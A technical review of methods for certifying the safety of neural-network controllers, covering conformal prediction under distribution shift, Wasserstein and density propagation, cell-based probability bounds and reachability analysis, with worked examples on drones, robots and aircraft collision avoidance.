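Zhao and colleagues apply this to runtime verification, which checks a specification while the machine is running. After observing the first part of a run, they predict the rest with a neural network and compute the margin of the predicted run. The score is the amount by which the predicted margin exceeded the true one in past runs. Subtracting a bound on this score from the current predicted margin gives a lower bound on the whole run's true margin that holds with probability 1 − δ.

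In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, five simulated drones fly among 14 obstacles. One of them must keep its distance from the ground and the obstacles and reach a goal within 120 steps. The method makes its prediction after 50 steps. The reference speed is 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the runs that represent deployment. They permit a failure rate of δ = 0.2 and use ε = 0.172. This makes the bound the 14th largest of 500 calibration scores. Without the allowance for shift, it would be the 100th largest. They repeated the test 50 times with 100 deployment runs each, and the share of runs that respected the bound was centred above the 80% target.

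Later experiments also required the drones to keep a communication link to a ground observer, and used five, seven or ten drones with ε between 0.077 and 0.145. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of 80% with five drones, but the robust version did not. In one comparison of three prediction networks with a target of 70%, the robust version reached 78%, 69% and 87%. With 100 runs, the 69% is within sampling error of the target.

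The value of ε deserves more scrutiny than the coverage. Zhao and colleagues computed the scores of 800 runs at the original speed and 500 at the new one, and estimated a smooth density for each set by placing a small bell curve on every score. They then integrated the difference between the two densities. They did this for three kinds of score and used the largest result. This procedure has several weaknesses as a source for a guarantee:

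- It gives an estimate, not an upper limit with a stated confidence. Smoothing tends to lower the distance and sampling error tends to raise it, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction.
- The test runs came from the same 500 deployment runs that determined ε, so the test was not independent of the estimate.
- It needs runs from deployment. An engineer who has 500 of them can calibrate on them directly, with no ε and a much less cautious bound.

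Zhao and colleagues say that they estimated ε to validate the algorithm and that in practice it serves as a tuning parameter. That is a fair use, but the guarantee then holds only if the real shift is no larger than the chosen ε. Even a speed change of less than 2% gave an ε of 0.172, so the method would have had no finite bound for a permitted failure rate of 17% or lower.

The estimate also measures the shift in the scores, which can be far smaller than the shift in the trajectories. In a simpler example, Zhao and colleagues add random noise to one recorded F-16 flight. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. They use ε = 0.142 for the scores, but the total variation between the whole trajectories, over the 106 moments that the specification covers, is about 0.74, far above the permitted failure rate of 0.2. The guarantee works only because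 it needs the distance between distributions of a single score per run. Each new specification therefore requires a new score and a new estimate of ε.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction to plan a vehicle's path among other road users, whose behaviour may change with traffic density, visibility or local customs. Such changes are hard to express in advance as one number. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues object in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) that methods based on f-divergences or the Wasserstein distance need exact knowledge of the set of possible distributions. An upper limit on the distance would be enough, but it has to come from outside the calibration data.

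Other methods adjust the bound using recent data. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) builds on adaptive conformal prediction, which re-estimates the quantile while the machine is running. The guarantee from adaptive conformal prediction generally concerns the average error rate over a long period, so the permitted errors could all occur during one storm. *Neural Barriers* (2026) keeps a rolling set of recent calibration data and weights the data to account for the shift. The weights should be the ratios of the new probabilities to the old ones, and if the engineer has to estimate these ratios, the coverage can fall below the target.

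### Shifts that the controller causes

A distribution can also shift because the engineer acts on the bound. If the engineer gives a car a larger safety allowance because calibration showed it was needed, the car drives differently, visits different states and encounters different errors, so the original calibration runs no longer represent its behavior.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this makes a safe system fail every time. A safety filter uses a model to predict the state, and changes each command as little as possible while keeping the state in the safe set for any model error up to r. The engineer sets r to a conformal bound on the model's error. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that a command u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers x instead of raising it.

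During calibration the command is always −0.3, which makes x rise, and every run is safe. The 90% bound on the model error over two time units is about 1.34. With this bound and the paper's settings, the filter requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. This is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so it pushes the state down, and x falls below 0 in every run. The bound was correct for the calibration runs, but the model error exceeds it in every new run.

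The same effect may explain why, in Tabbara and colleagues' experiments, the network with the largest allowance for overestimated safety had the most failures, 11 in 50 runs. Its backup controller took over much earlier than during training, in states it had rarely encountered. The grid-frequency controller has a milder version of the problem because it is calibrated on runs without a safety allowance but deployed with one. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* therefore states that its guarantee holds only approximately and checks the coverage by experiment.

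#### Updating in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, developed a method for a car that drives near a pedestrian, and the 2026 paper extends it to safety filters. The car keeps a distance from the pedestrian's predicted path that includes an allowance r for prediction error. But the pedestrian reacts to the car, so changing r changes the error. The method updates r in rounds:

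1. Run the controller with the current allowance r and compute a conformal bound b on the prediction error in those runs.
2. Choose the smallest new allowance r′ that satisfies r′ ≥ b + κ·|r′ − r|.
3. Recompute the controller with r′ and repeat.

The number κ limits how much the prediction error can grow per unit of change in the allowance. It is the product of two sensitivities: how strongly the controller responds to the allowance, and how strongly the pedestrian's path responds to the controller. If b is below r and κ is less than 1, the solution is

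r′ = (b + κr)/(1 + κ)

The next allowance lies between b and the current allowance r, so the allowance shrinks but does not reach b in one step. In a test with six simulated quadcopters, the allowance starts at 8 metres, b is about 1.31 metres and κ is 0.6. The next allowance is (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after five rounds it is about 1 metre. The allowance settled in this test, but the convergence proof does not apply because it requires κ below 1/3.

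The pedestrian test, with 1,000 runs per round, shows most clearly why the extra term matters. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, but the predictor does not account for this. When r′ was set to b, without the extra term, the share of runs within the allowance fell almost to zero in the early rounds. With the term, the share stayed at or above the 90% target, and the allowance settled near 0.78.

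The 2026 paper tests the safety-filter version on a robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles. The target was again that 90% of runs stay within the allowance:

| Rule for the allowance | Runs within the allowance | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate, no extra term | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate, with the extra term | 99.8% | 100% |

All three rules kept the robot safe, as did every rule in the quadcopter test. The 2025 paper explains that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. These experiments therefore do not show that the method prevents collisions, though they do support the claim that the bound remains valid.

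The 99.8% also reflects a cautious formula. Both papers guarantee the bound for the calibration set actually drawn, with 95% confidence in the maze. With 200 runs and a permitted failure rate of 10%, their formula selects the third largest error, while the exact binomial calculation would allow the 13th largest. The 95% confidence applies to each round separately. The 5% error permitted in each round adds up to 100% over 20 rounds, so the theorem guarantees nothing about all the rounds together. Reaching 95% confidence for all 20 would take at least 300 runs per round with this formula.

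If an engineer can test between updates, it is simpler to freeze the new controller and count its failures in fresh runs. The iterative methods are useful when the new controller must be safe from its first run. The guarantee then depends on κ being a true upper limit. The papers' limit on the controller's effect on the error grows exponentially with run length, but κ must stay below 1 for the update formula to work.

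## Carrying a whole distribution through the control loop

An engineer who has a model of the closed loop can start with a distribution of states and compute the distribution after each step, instead of estimating it by sampling. An exact answer is rarely possible with a neural network in the loop, so the engineer approximates the distribution and tries to bound the error.

### What one step does to a Wasserstein distance

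Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. Take two distributions P and Q of the current state and pair their states so that the average distance is smallest. Then move both members of each pair one step forward under the same disturbance. No pair ends up more than L times as far apart as before, so

W(P after one step, Q after one step) ≤ L × W(P, Q)

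After t steps, the Wasserstein distance can be at most Lᵗ times its initial value. If L is 1.1, it can grow by a factor of about 117 in 50 steps, so an initial gap of 1 millimetre could become about 12 centimetres. If L is 0.9, the loop is contracting, and at most about 0.5% of the initial gap can remain after 50 steps.

L describes the worst pair of states, so the true distance may grow much more slowly. A stable loop can have an L above 1, because a difference between two runs may grow for a few steps before it shrinks toward zero. In that case, the engineer can look for a constant below 1 over several steps combined, or measure distance in different units.

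The rule bounds the distance at each time step separately. With a buffer around the unsafe set, it also bounds the probability of being unsafe at that step, but a bound for the entire run requires adding up the bounds for all steps.

### Replacing a distribution by finitely many points

A computer can't push every possible state through a neural network, but it can push a few hundred. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, turn this into a method with a certified error:

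1. Choose N points and assign every state to the nearest one.
2. Move all the probability in each region to its point, and compute the typical distance ε that it moved.
3. Send the N points, with their probabilities, through one step of the loop.
4. Update the bound θ on the distance between the approximate and the true distribution: θ(t+1) = L × (θ(t) + ε).

The experiments use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance under the pairing that minimizes it. It is never smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and the same rule for L applies.

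For a position that is uniform between 0 and 1 metre, 100 evenly spaced points give an ε of about 3 millimetres. The method replaces the noise by points too and combines them with the states, which multiplies the number of points. It then has to reduce them again, which adds a new ε at every step. If ε stays the same, θ reaches 3.7 metres after 50 steps when L is 1.1, but when L is 0.9 it never exceeds L × ε/(1 − L), or 2.6 centimetres.

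Figueiredo and colleagues improve on L by treating each point c separately. They look for two numbers α and β such that, for every state x,

‖f(x) − f(c)‖² ≤ α × ‖x − c‖² + β

where f is one step of the loop. The new error bound is the square root of α_max × (θ + ε)² plus the average of β, weighted by the probability at each point. Where the loop is steep but the car is unlikely to be, the engineer can accept a large β in exchange for a smaller α. The large β then counts for little because its weight is small.

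They tested the method on a three-dimensional system whose dynamics are a neural-network layer, and on Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. The table compares the bounds with the distance they estimated from 500,000 samples:

| Step | Neural layer: estimated | With L | With α and β | Mountain Car: estimated | With L | With α and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
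| 1 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.041 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.076 | 99 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.068 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 |

The neural layer is contracting, so both bounds level off, though the better one is still 16 times the estimated distance. For Mountain Car, the bound with L doubles at every step, while the bound with α and β levels off because the car's position and speed are limited. Once it has levelled off, it hardly depends on the error from the previous step. Nearly the same bound would hold for any distribution of the car's state, so it does not show that the approximation is good, even though it is.

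The number of points needed also grows with the dimension. For a linear test system, 1,000 well-placed points gave a one-step bound of 0.009 in one dimension and 0.21 in four. Evenly spaced points gave a bound of 0.62 in four dimensions.

### Noise and starts with uncertain distributions

Engineers usually estimate the distribution of gusts or starting positions from data, so they don't know it exactly. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) represents this partial knowledge with a Wasserstein ball, also called an ambiguity set. The ball contains every distribution whose distance from a central one is no more than a chosen radius.

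At each step, their method replaces the central distribution by points and moves the points through the loop. It then puts a copy of the estimated noise distribution around each of them. The noise therefore never has to become a set of points, which saves a lot of computation. The radius of the next ball is the error bound from the previous method plus the radius θ_ω of the noise ball. In a contracting loop it settles at no more than

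(θ_ω + L × ε)/(1 − L)

Uncertainty about the start dies out, but uncertainty about the noise returns at every step.

One of the test systems is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained to reproduce the motion of a pendulum. It stands for the machine and not for its controller, but the same calculation works if f includes a controller network. After 20 steps, the radius of the ball was:

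| Radius at the start | Noise radius 0.001 | Noise radius 0.01 | Noise radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 2.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 2.60 |

Adams and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in the last column to the exponential accumulation of noise uncertainty. In their pendulum figures, however, the growth is almost linear, with each unit of noise radius adding about 21 units over 20 steps. In the top left entry, the two radii account for only about 0.02 of the 0.42. The rest comes from replacing the distribution with points and from loose bounds on how the network responds to input changes.

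A ball of radius 0.42 is too large for most safety statements. The buffer has to be about 1.9 units wide to ensure at most a 5% probability that the true state is unsafe while its paired state from the central distribution is outside the buffer. For comparison, the pendulum starts only about 2 units from the origin. The paper instead plots circles that are certain to contain the mean of the true distribution, and concludes for another system that the mean never enters an obstacle. But the mean is a poor guide to collisions. It may lie inside an obstacle that no robot touches, if half the robots pass on the left and half on the right, and it can stay clear of an obstacle that 10% of the robots hit. Even a small ball describes only one time step, not the entire run.

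### A Wasserstein ball as a constraint for a planner

*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) uses the ball in model predictive control to plan a robot's motion among moving obstacles. The planner predicts the joint distribution of the robot's and the obstacles' states and places a ball of radius ρ around it. It accepts a plan only if the collision probability is at most β under every distribution in the ball.

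There are infinitely many such distributions, but the worst one is easy to describe: it moves the predicted outcomes that are already closest to a collision into a collision. Let d be an outcome's distance from the set of collisions. Under the 2-Wasserstein distance, moving the closest share β of outcomes costs β times their average d², and the ball allows a total cost of ρ². The constraint is therefore

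average of d² over the closest share β of outcomes ≥ ρ²/β

Hakobyan and colleagues write this condition as a conditional value-at-risk and prove that it is equivalent to the original constraint. For β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.04, the average must be at least 0.032. If the closest 5% of outcomes are all the same distance from a collision, that distance must be at least 0.18, more than four times the radius ρ.

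The guarantee requires the true distribution to lie in the ball. The ball's radius has two parts. One covers the obstacles and comes from samples of their positions. The other covers errors in the robot's model, which can't be sampled because the robot runs only once. A second controller therefore compares the measured state with a prediction a thousand times a second and compensates for the difference. With this compensation, a theorem gives a fixed limit on how far the true distribution can drift from the predicted one.

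In simulation, the robot followed four paths, with 100 runs on each. Without the second controller, between 8% and 86% of runs failed because of a collision, a planning problem with no solution or numerical instability. With it, no run failed on three of the paths and 1% failed on the fourth, a spiral, although the paper's text reports no failures. These results support the design more than the certificate, because Hakobyan and colleagues started from the certified radius but then tuned it. They also represented each predicted distribution by only 40 samples, so the closest 5% consisted of two samples. The model is linear apart from the errors, and neither controller is a neural network.

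The guarantee covers each planning time separately, and only if the planner finds a solution at that time. It does not cover the moments in between, and the permitted collision probability β can add up from one planning time to the next.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) places the ball around the distribution of the disturbances instead. The radius and the number of recorded disturbances determine the probability that the ball contains the true distribution. *Learn-To-Propagate* (November 2026) learns balls around finite sets of points from data and carries them through nonlinear dynamics while a planner builds a tree of possible paths. Each ball covers only a bounded region, and a separate interval limits the probability of being outside that region. The ball and the interval together bound the probability of an unsafe set for one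 propagated distribution at a time.

### Following the density along a trajectory

If the start is uncertain but there is no noise, the probability density obeys an exact law. Write the closed loop in continuous time as dx/dt = f(x), where f now gives the rate of change of the state. The density ρ(x, t) satisfies the Liouville equation,

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρf) = 0

which states that probability moves around but never appears or disappears. The divergence ∇·f measures how fast nearby trajectories spread out. Along a single trajectory that starts at x₀, the equation has the solution

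density at time t = ρ₀(x₀) × exp(−∫ ∇·f dt)

where ρ₀ is the starting density and the integral runs from 0 to t. Suppose a controller shrinks a car's deviation from the lane centre at a rate of 50% per second, so that f(x) = −0.5x and the divergence is −0.5. Cars that start evenly spread within 1 metre of the centre have a density of 0.5 per metre. After two seconds the density is e times as high, about 1.36 per metre, and all the cars are within 0.37 metres of the centre.

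*Density-based Stochastic Reachability Computation for Occupancy Prediction in Automated Driving* (2020) applies the Liouville equation to a car under a given control policy. The equation gives the density at each sampled state. An ordinary simulation yields only the states, so the engineer has to estimate the density from them.

In *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict both the state at time t and the exponential factor. The factor does not depend on the starting density, so the same network works for any distribution of starting states. A verification program then divides the starting states into cells on which the network is linear and bounds the density in each. Adding up the probabilities of the cells that reach an obstacle gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of hitting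 it.

In a test with a ground robot, these values fell from about 4% to below 0.001% as uncertainty about the robot's starting state shrank. A worst-case analysis would report a possible collision every time. Five of the ten test systems had neural controllers, and the largest had 16 state variables. The network could estimate densities for all ten, but the cell calculation worked for only four.

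The probability range is weaker than a proof because it describes the learned network, whose error the method does not bound, and uses the starting density at each cell's centre for the whole cell. It also applies only to fixed times, not to the whole run. Because there is no noise, an engineer could extend it to the run by adding up the starting probability of every cell that reaches the obstacle at any checked time, counting each cell once. This would not work with gusts, because the same starting state can lead to many different runs.

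*Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States* (Meng, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) uses the learned density to estimate collision risk for a model predictive controller, which replans when the risk is too high. *Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery* (2026) studies whole families of starting densities and uses the resulting changes to detect faults. The ordinary reachable set is the special case in which each starting density puts all its probability on a single state.

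### Cells that bound the probability for the entire run

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) bounds the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe. For each small cell of the state space, a verification program lists every command the network could give somewhere in that cell. The cells and commands form a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state.

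Let B(c) be the bound for cell c. Every cell that overlaps the unsafe set has B = 1. For the others,

B(c) = largest, over the possible commands, of the sum of pᵢ × Bᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome, such as a gust from the left, and Bᵢ is the largest bound among the cells to which that outcome can lead. Suppose that in one cell the network might steer left or go straight:

| Command | Calm air (90%): worst next cell | Gust (10%): worst next cell | Sum |
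|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.048 |
| Straight | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.085 |

The cell's bound is 0.085, even if the network goes straight in only a tiny part of the cell. The computer repeats the calculation until the values settle. Each cell's bound includes everything that can happen later, so it covers the entire run from any starting point in the cell.

The finite-point method could cover the run in a similar way if the model froze each trajectory when it entered the unsafe set. But if two neighbouring states lay on either side of the boundary, one would freeze while the other kept moving, so L would be infinite and β would have to account for the jump.

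#### Aircraft collision avoidance

The paper applies the method to neural networks loosely modelled on the collision avoidance system ACAS X. Once a second, a network advises the pilot, for example to climb or not to descend. Each encounter begins 40 seconds before the horizontal separation between the aircraft falls below 500 feet, and it is unsafe if they are within 100 feet of each other vertically when that happens. In the model, the pilot responds after a short delay and, following any advice to change or limit the vertical speed, has a 20% chance at each step of accelerating the wrong way.

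The size of the cells largely determines whether the bound is useful. In a simplified version, in which the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second, the highest bound for any start was:

| Where the method splits cells | Cells | Computing time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the advice changes | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| Also where possible next cells differ in B by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
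| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| Also where the possible commands differ in B by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

For the full model, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that, from any starting point, the probability of a near collision 40 seconds later is below 6.05%, or below 4.73% for level flight. Simulations from many starting points showed a similar pattern with somewhat lower probabilities, so the bound is fairly tight.

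A probability of 6% per encounter would be unacceptable in service, but it includes the assumed pilot errors and applies only once an encounter has begun. If pilots respond worse than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation is still useful for finding faults, and early in the project it exposed an error in how the researchers had generated the networks' policy.

The worst-case number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits networks that read a few physical quantities rather than camera images. Later work has mainly relaxed the need to know the probabilities. The 2025 method for data-driven policy synthesis, for example, uses samples to estimate a range for each transition probability. Figueiredo and colleagues note that newer cell methods also allow uncertain distributions but still must divide the whole state space. The points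 in their own method can be concentrated where most of the probability lies, which makes higher dimensions easier to handle, but their certificate covers only one time step at a time.

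## Reachable sets: checking every allowed start instead of a sample

Most of the methods in the last section need probabilities for the starts and the gusts. Engineers often know only the allowed range, for example that a car starts within 1 metre of the lane centre and that no gust moves it by more than 5 centimetres per step. Reachability analysis needs only these ranges. For each step, it computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can be in. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no allowed start or disturbance can cause a failure, even if the start is very rare or an adversary chooses the gusts. The calculation gives no probabilities, so it can't distinguish a failure that happens in half of all runs from one that almost never happens.

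### The computation

1. Describe all allowed starts as a set, for example by an interval for each state variable.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the network can give from those states.
3. Combine the states, commands and allowed disturbances into a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Compare this set with the unsafe states. If they do not overlap, return to step 2 with the new set, and continue until the end of the run.

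The sets from steps 2 and 3 are usually larger than the exact ones, which a computer can rarely calculate. Checking a larger set cannot miss a failure, but the set may overlap the unsafe states even if no real run reaches them. The engineer then has to refine the calculation or find an actual run that fails.

### A controller with two neurons

Take a machine with one state variable x, whose next state is

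x′ = 1.2x + u

Without a command u, the state grows by 20% at every step. The controller is a network of two rectified linear units. Such a unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs 0 for a negative one. The network computes

u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x)

which equals −x. The next state is therefore 0.2x, and from starts between −1 and 1 the true reachable set after one step is [−0.2, 0.2].

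Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, gives a much larger set. Each unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1. The term 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, so the sum lies in [−2.2, 2.2]. The state could reach 2.2 only if x and u were both 1, but the network gives u = −1 when x = 1. The method treats x and u as independent, so it includes cases where the controller pushes the state away from zero. After five steps the interval is [−51.5, 51.5], while the true state is within 0.00032 of zero.

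Splitting the starts into small pieces tightens the bound. With 20 pieces of width 0.1, the outermost piece [0.9, 1] gives commands between −1 and −0.9 and next states between 0.08 and 0.3. All the pieces together give a bound of [−0.3, 0.3]. But each piece has grown from a width of 0.1 to 0.22, so the engineer has to split again at the next step. For a machine with 12 state variables, splitting each variable into 20 pieces gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ boxes.

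### Keeping each command with its state

Better methods record how the command depends on the state, so that the two can cancel. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues use star sets in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. A star set contains the points formed by multiplying fixed vectors by coefficients and adding them to a centre, where the coefficients satisfy linear constraints. The example needs one coefficient α, with x = α and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The method splits the set where a unit switches on or off, here at α = 0. For α ≥ 0, the units output 0 and α, so u = −α and the next state is 1.2α − α = 0.2α. The other half gives the same formula, so the two halves together give exactly [−0.2, 0.2]. This precision can take a lot of computation, because every unit whose input can be positive or negative may split each piece again. A network with 300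 such units could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ pieces.

Linear relaxation avoids the splits by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least a·z, where the engineer may choose any slope a from 0 to 1. Applying these lines to both units gives

x′ ≤ 0.5 + (0.7 − a)x

With a = 0.7, the next state is at most 0.5, and by symmetry at least −0.5. With a = 0.5, the bound widens to [−0.7, 0.7], so the choice of slope matters. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, combines such lines through all layers of a network.

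A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses Taylor models because they propagate well through nonlinear dynamics. In the example, max(0, z) differs from z/2 + z²/2 + 1/16 by at most 1/16. Subtracting one unit from the other cancels the squares and constants and leaves u = −x with an error of at most 1/8, so the next state lies in [−0.325, 0.325]. The formal definition requires a differentiable function, and a rectified linear unit has a kink at zero, so Taylor models are better suited to networks with smooth units.

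The next table shows how far from zero each method allows the state to be, if the computer reduces the set to an interval after every step:

| Method | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2.2 | 4.84 | 51.5 |
| Linear relaxation, best slope | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Polynomial with error interval | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.0036 |
| Star set (exact) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.00032 |

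With more than one state variable, the shape used to enclose the set can cause further errors. Suppose a two-variable state turns by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of starting states returns to its original position after eight steps. But if the computer encloses the tilted square in an upright one after each step, the sides grow by a factor of √2 each time and end up 16 times too long. Star sets avoid this because they can tilt. Another remedy is to bound the whole run in one calculation, which takes more memory and time than bounding it step by step.

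### Safety for unlimited time

Computing one set per step covers only the steps computed. In the example, however, linear relaxation shows that every start in [−1, 1] leads in one step to a state in [−0.5, 0.5], which is inside [−1, 1]. The same argument applies to every later step, so the state never leaves [−1, 1]. A set that the closed loop cannot leave is called an invariant. If an invariant contains all the allowed starts and no unsafe state, the controller is safe for unlimited time.

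A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function B of the state. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) list three conditions: B is at most some level η at every start, is above η at every unsafe state, and never increases along a run. For the two-neuron controller, B(x) = x² works with η = 1 if the unsafe states are those below −1 or above 1. If the engineer can't find such a function, the controller may still be safe, because for nonlinear systems the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A more flexible version lets B rise by a limited amount in a single step, as long as B is never higher than it was k steps earlier.

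*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) obtains invariants from proofs that control engineers have already published. Such a proof shows that a machine is safe as long as every command follows certain rules, which leave the controller some freedom. For example, a car that is closing on a slower car at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of more than 10 metres to avoid a crash. If the controller chooses a command every 0.1 seconds, it may hold its speed only when the gap exceeds 11 metres, because the car closes another metre before it can brake.

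The verification program then only has to check that the network's command follows the rules in every state of the invariant. It does not have to follow the car from step to step, so no errors accumulate. Teuber and colleagues generate this check automatically from the existing proof. They also provide an algorithm for conditions with squares and products, such as those on braking distance, since most programs that verify networks accept only linear conditions. A network that breaks the rules somewhere may still be safe, because the rules can be stricter than necessary.

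### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its original lookup tables fill hundreds of gigabytes. Researchers reduced them to about 2 gigabytes and then trained 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, to replace them. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds as input, and selects one of five options: no turn, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

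These networks became a popular benchmark for checks at a single instant, such as whether the scores are appropriate for a given range of inputs. These checks do not show whether a series of turns prevents a collision, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed the closed loop for the five networks that apply when both aircraft are at the same altitude. They defined ten encounters on a collision course, such as a head-on approach or an aircraft closing in from the right. In each, the aircraft the networks control starts anywhere in a box 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long. The other aircraft flies straight from a fixed point, and both speeds and starting headings are fixed. The run is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other.

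The main difficulty is that the networks choose between separate options. If a set of states includes some for which the advice is "left" and others for which it is "right", the program has to follow both. With two possible options at every step, combining every set with every option produces 781,250 sets after ten steps. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reduce this to 512 by keeping track of which option belongs to which set.

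Two programs, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten encounters safe. On average, NNV took about 39 hours per encounter and nnenum took 172 seconds. nnenum was faster mainly because it splits sets only when necessary and uses a simpler calculation for the aircraft's motion. The earlier interval-based method of Clavière and colleagues had verified only 75% of the starting area in the seven encounters where the other aircraft approaches from the side.

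The two programs sometimes computed different flight paths. In one encounter, where a faster aircraft approaches from behind, they sometimes produced different advice from the same start. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the positions differed sideways by 243 feet on average and by up to about 1,100 feet, more than twice the safety distance. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect the cause is small differences in how the programs solve the equations of motion. Both programs classified the encounter as safe, but a set computed by one may not contain the other's runs, let alone those of a real aircraft.

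The published sets show only the decision times, so they could miss a collision between decisions. NNV can also cover the time in between. In the head-on encounter, the aircraft approach each other at 1,200 feet per second and the networks decide every two seconds, so the distance can shrink by 2,400 feet between decisions. The reported distances between the aircraft are far above 500 feet, which makes a missed collision less likely.

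Bak and Tran, who also worked on this study, reached a different conclusion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They worked backwards from collisions through a grid of states and found starts from which the networks steer the aircraft into a collision, even when its sensors are perfect, its turns take effect immediately and the other aircraft flies straight.

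The two results are compatible because the ten boxes, with fixed speeds and headings, cover a tiny part of all possible encounters, and the networks can fail outside them. Working backwards from collisions can find dangerous starts that nobody thought to list. Both analyses assume ideal conditions, so a slow response or a wrong sensor reading could still cause a collision in one of the ten encounters proved safe. The same assumption strengthens the finding of danger, because networks that fail even under ideal conditions need correction.

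Teuber and colleagues checked a related benchmark, in which networks advise pilots to climb or descend. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and, in others, listed every region of states that contains a counterexample. Engineers can use such a list to retrain the network or to switch to a backup controller in those regions.

Set-based methods are less suitable when the model includes human error. The cell-based method in the last section gave a collision probability of at most 6.05% for pilots who sometimes accelerate the wrong way. A reachable set must include the run in which the pilot accelerates the wrong way every time, so it would probably show only that a collision is possible.

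### How large a network the tools can handle

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) say in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that current network-verification tools can handle reachability only for networks of up to a few hundred neurons. The planners they want to use, such as diffusion models that generate a robot's path from an image or a written command, often have millions of parameters, so they verify a small tracking controller instead. The planner proposes a path, and the controller, which has at most 100 neurons, steers the robot along it. For one fixed path, the closed loop contains only the controller and the robot's dynamics, so the tools can bound every run that starts in a given box, under bounded disturbances.

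Nath and colleagues repeat this for many paths before deployment and store those that pass. During operation, the robot follows a stored path chosen to keep its behaviour close to the planner's where that is safe. One of their examples is a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. The proof covers the stored paths, not the planner, so a new path needs its own proof before the robot may follow it. The proof also holds only if the obstacles are where the engineer assumed.

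Camera input is harder because a tiny camera movement can change every pixel. If the engineer allows each pixel to vary independently, most of the resulting images are noise that no camera would record, and the bounds become useless. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead describes the image by the objects in it. One of its test systems, Acrobot, has two linked arms. If the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, its picture rotates by that angle, and the program bounds each pixel by linear functions of the angle. The program does the same for the second arm, combines the two pictures with the background, and uses a version of CROWN to pass the result through the controller.

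The largest images have 100 by 100 pixels in colour, or 30,000 inputs. Bounding one of them took 4 to 26 seconds, depending on the system. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps in all three test systems, but they grew looser with time and were generally looser for larger images. Each image size had its own controller, and Estornell and colleagues point out that the controllers for larger images may also behave less predictably.

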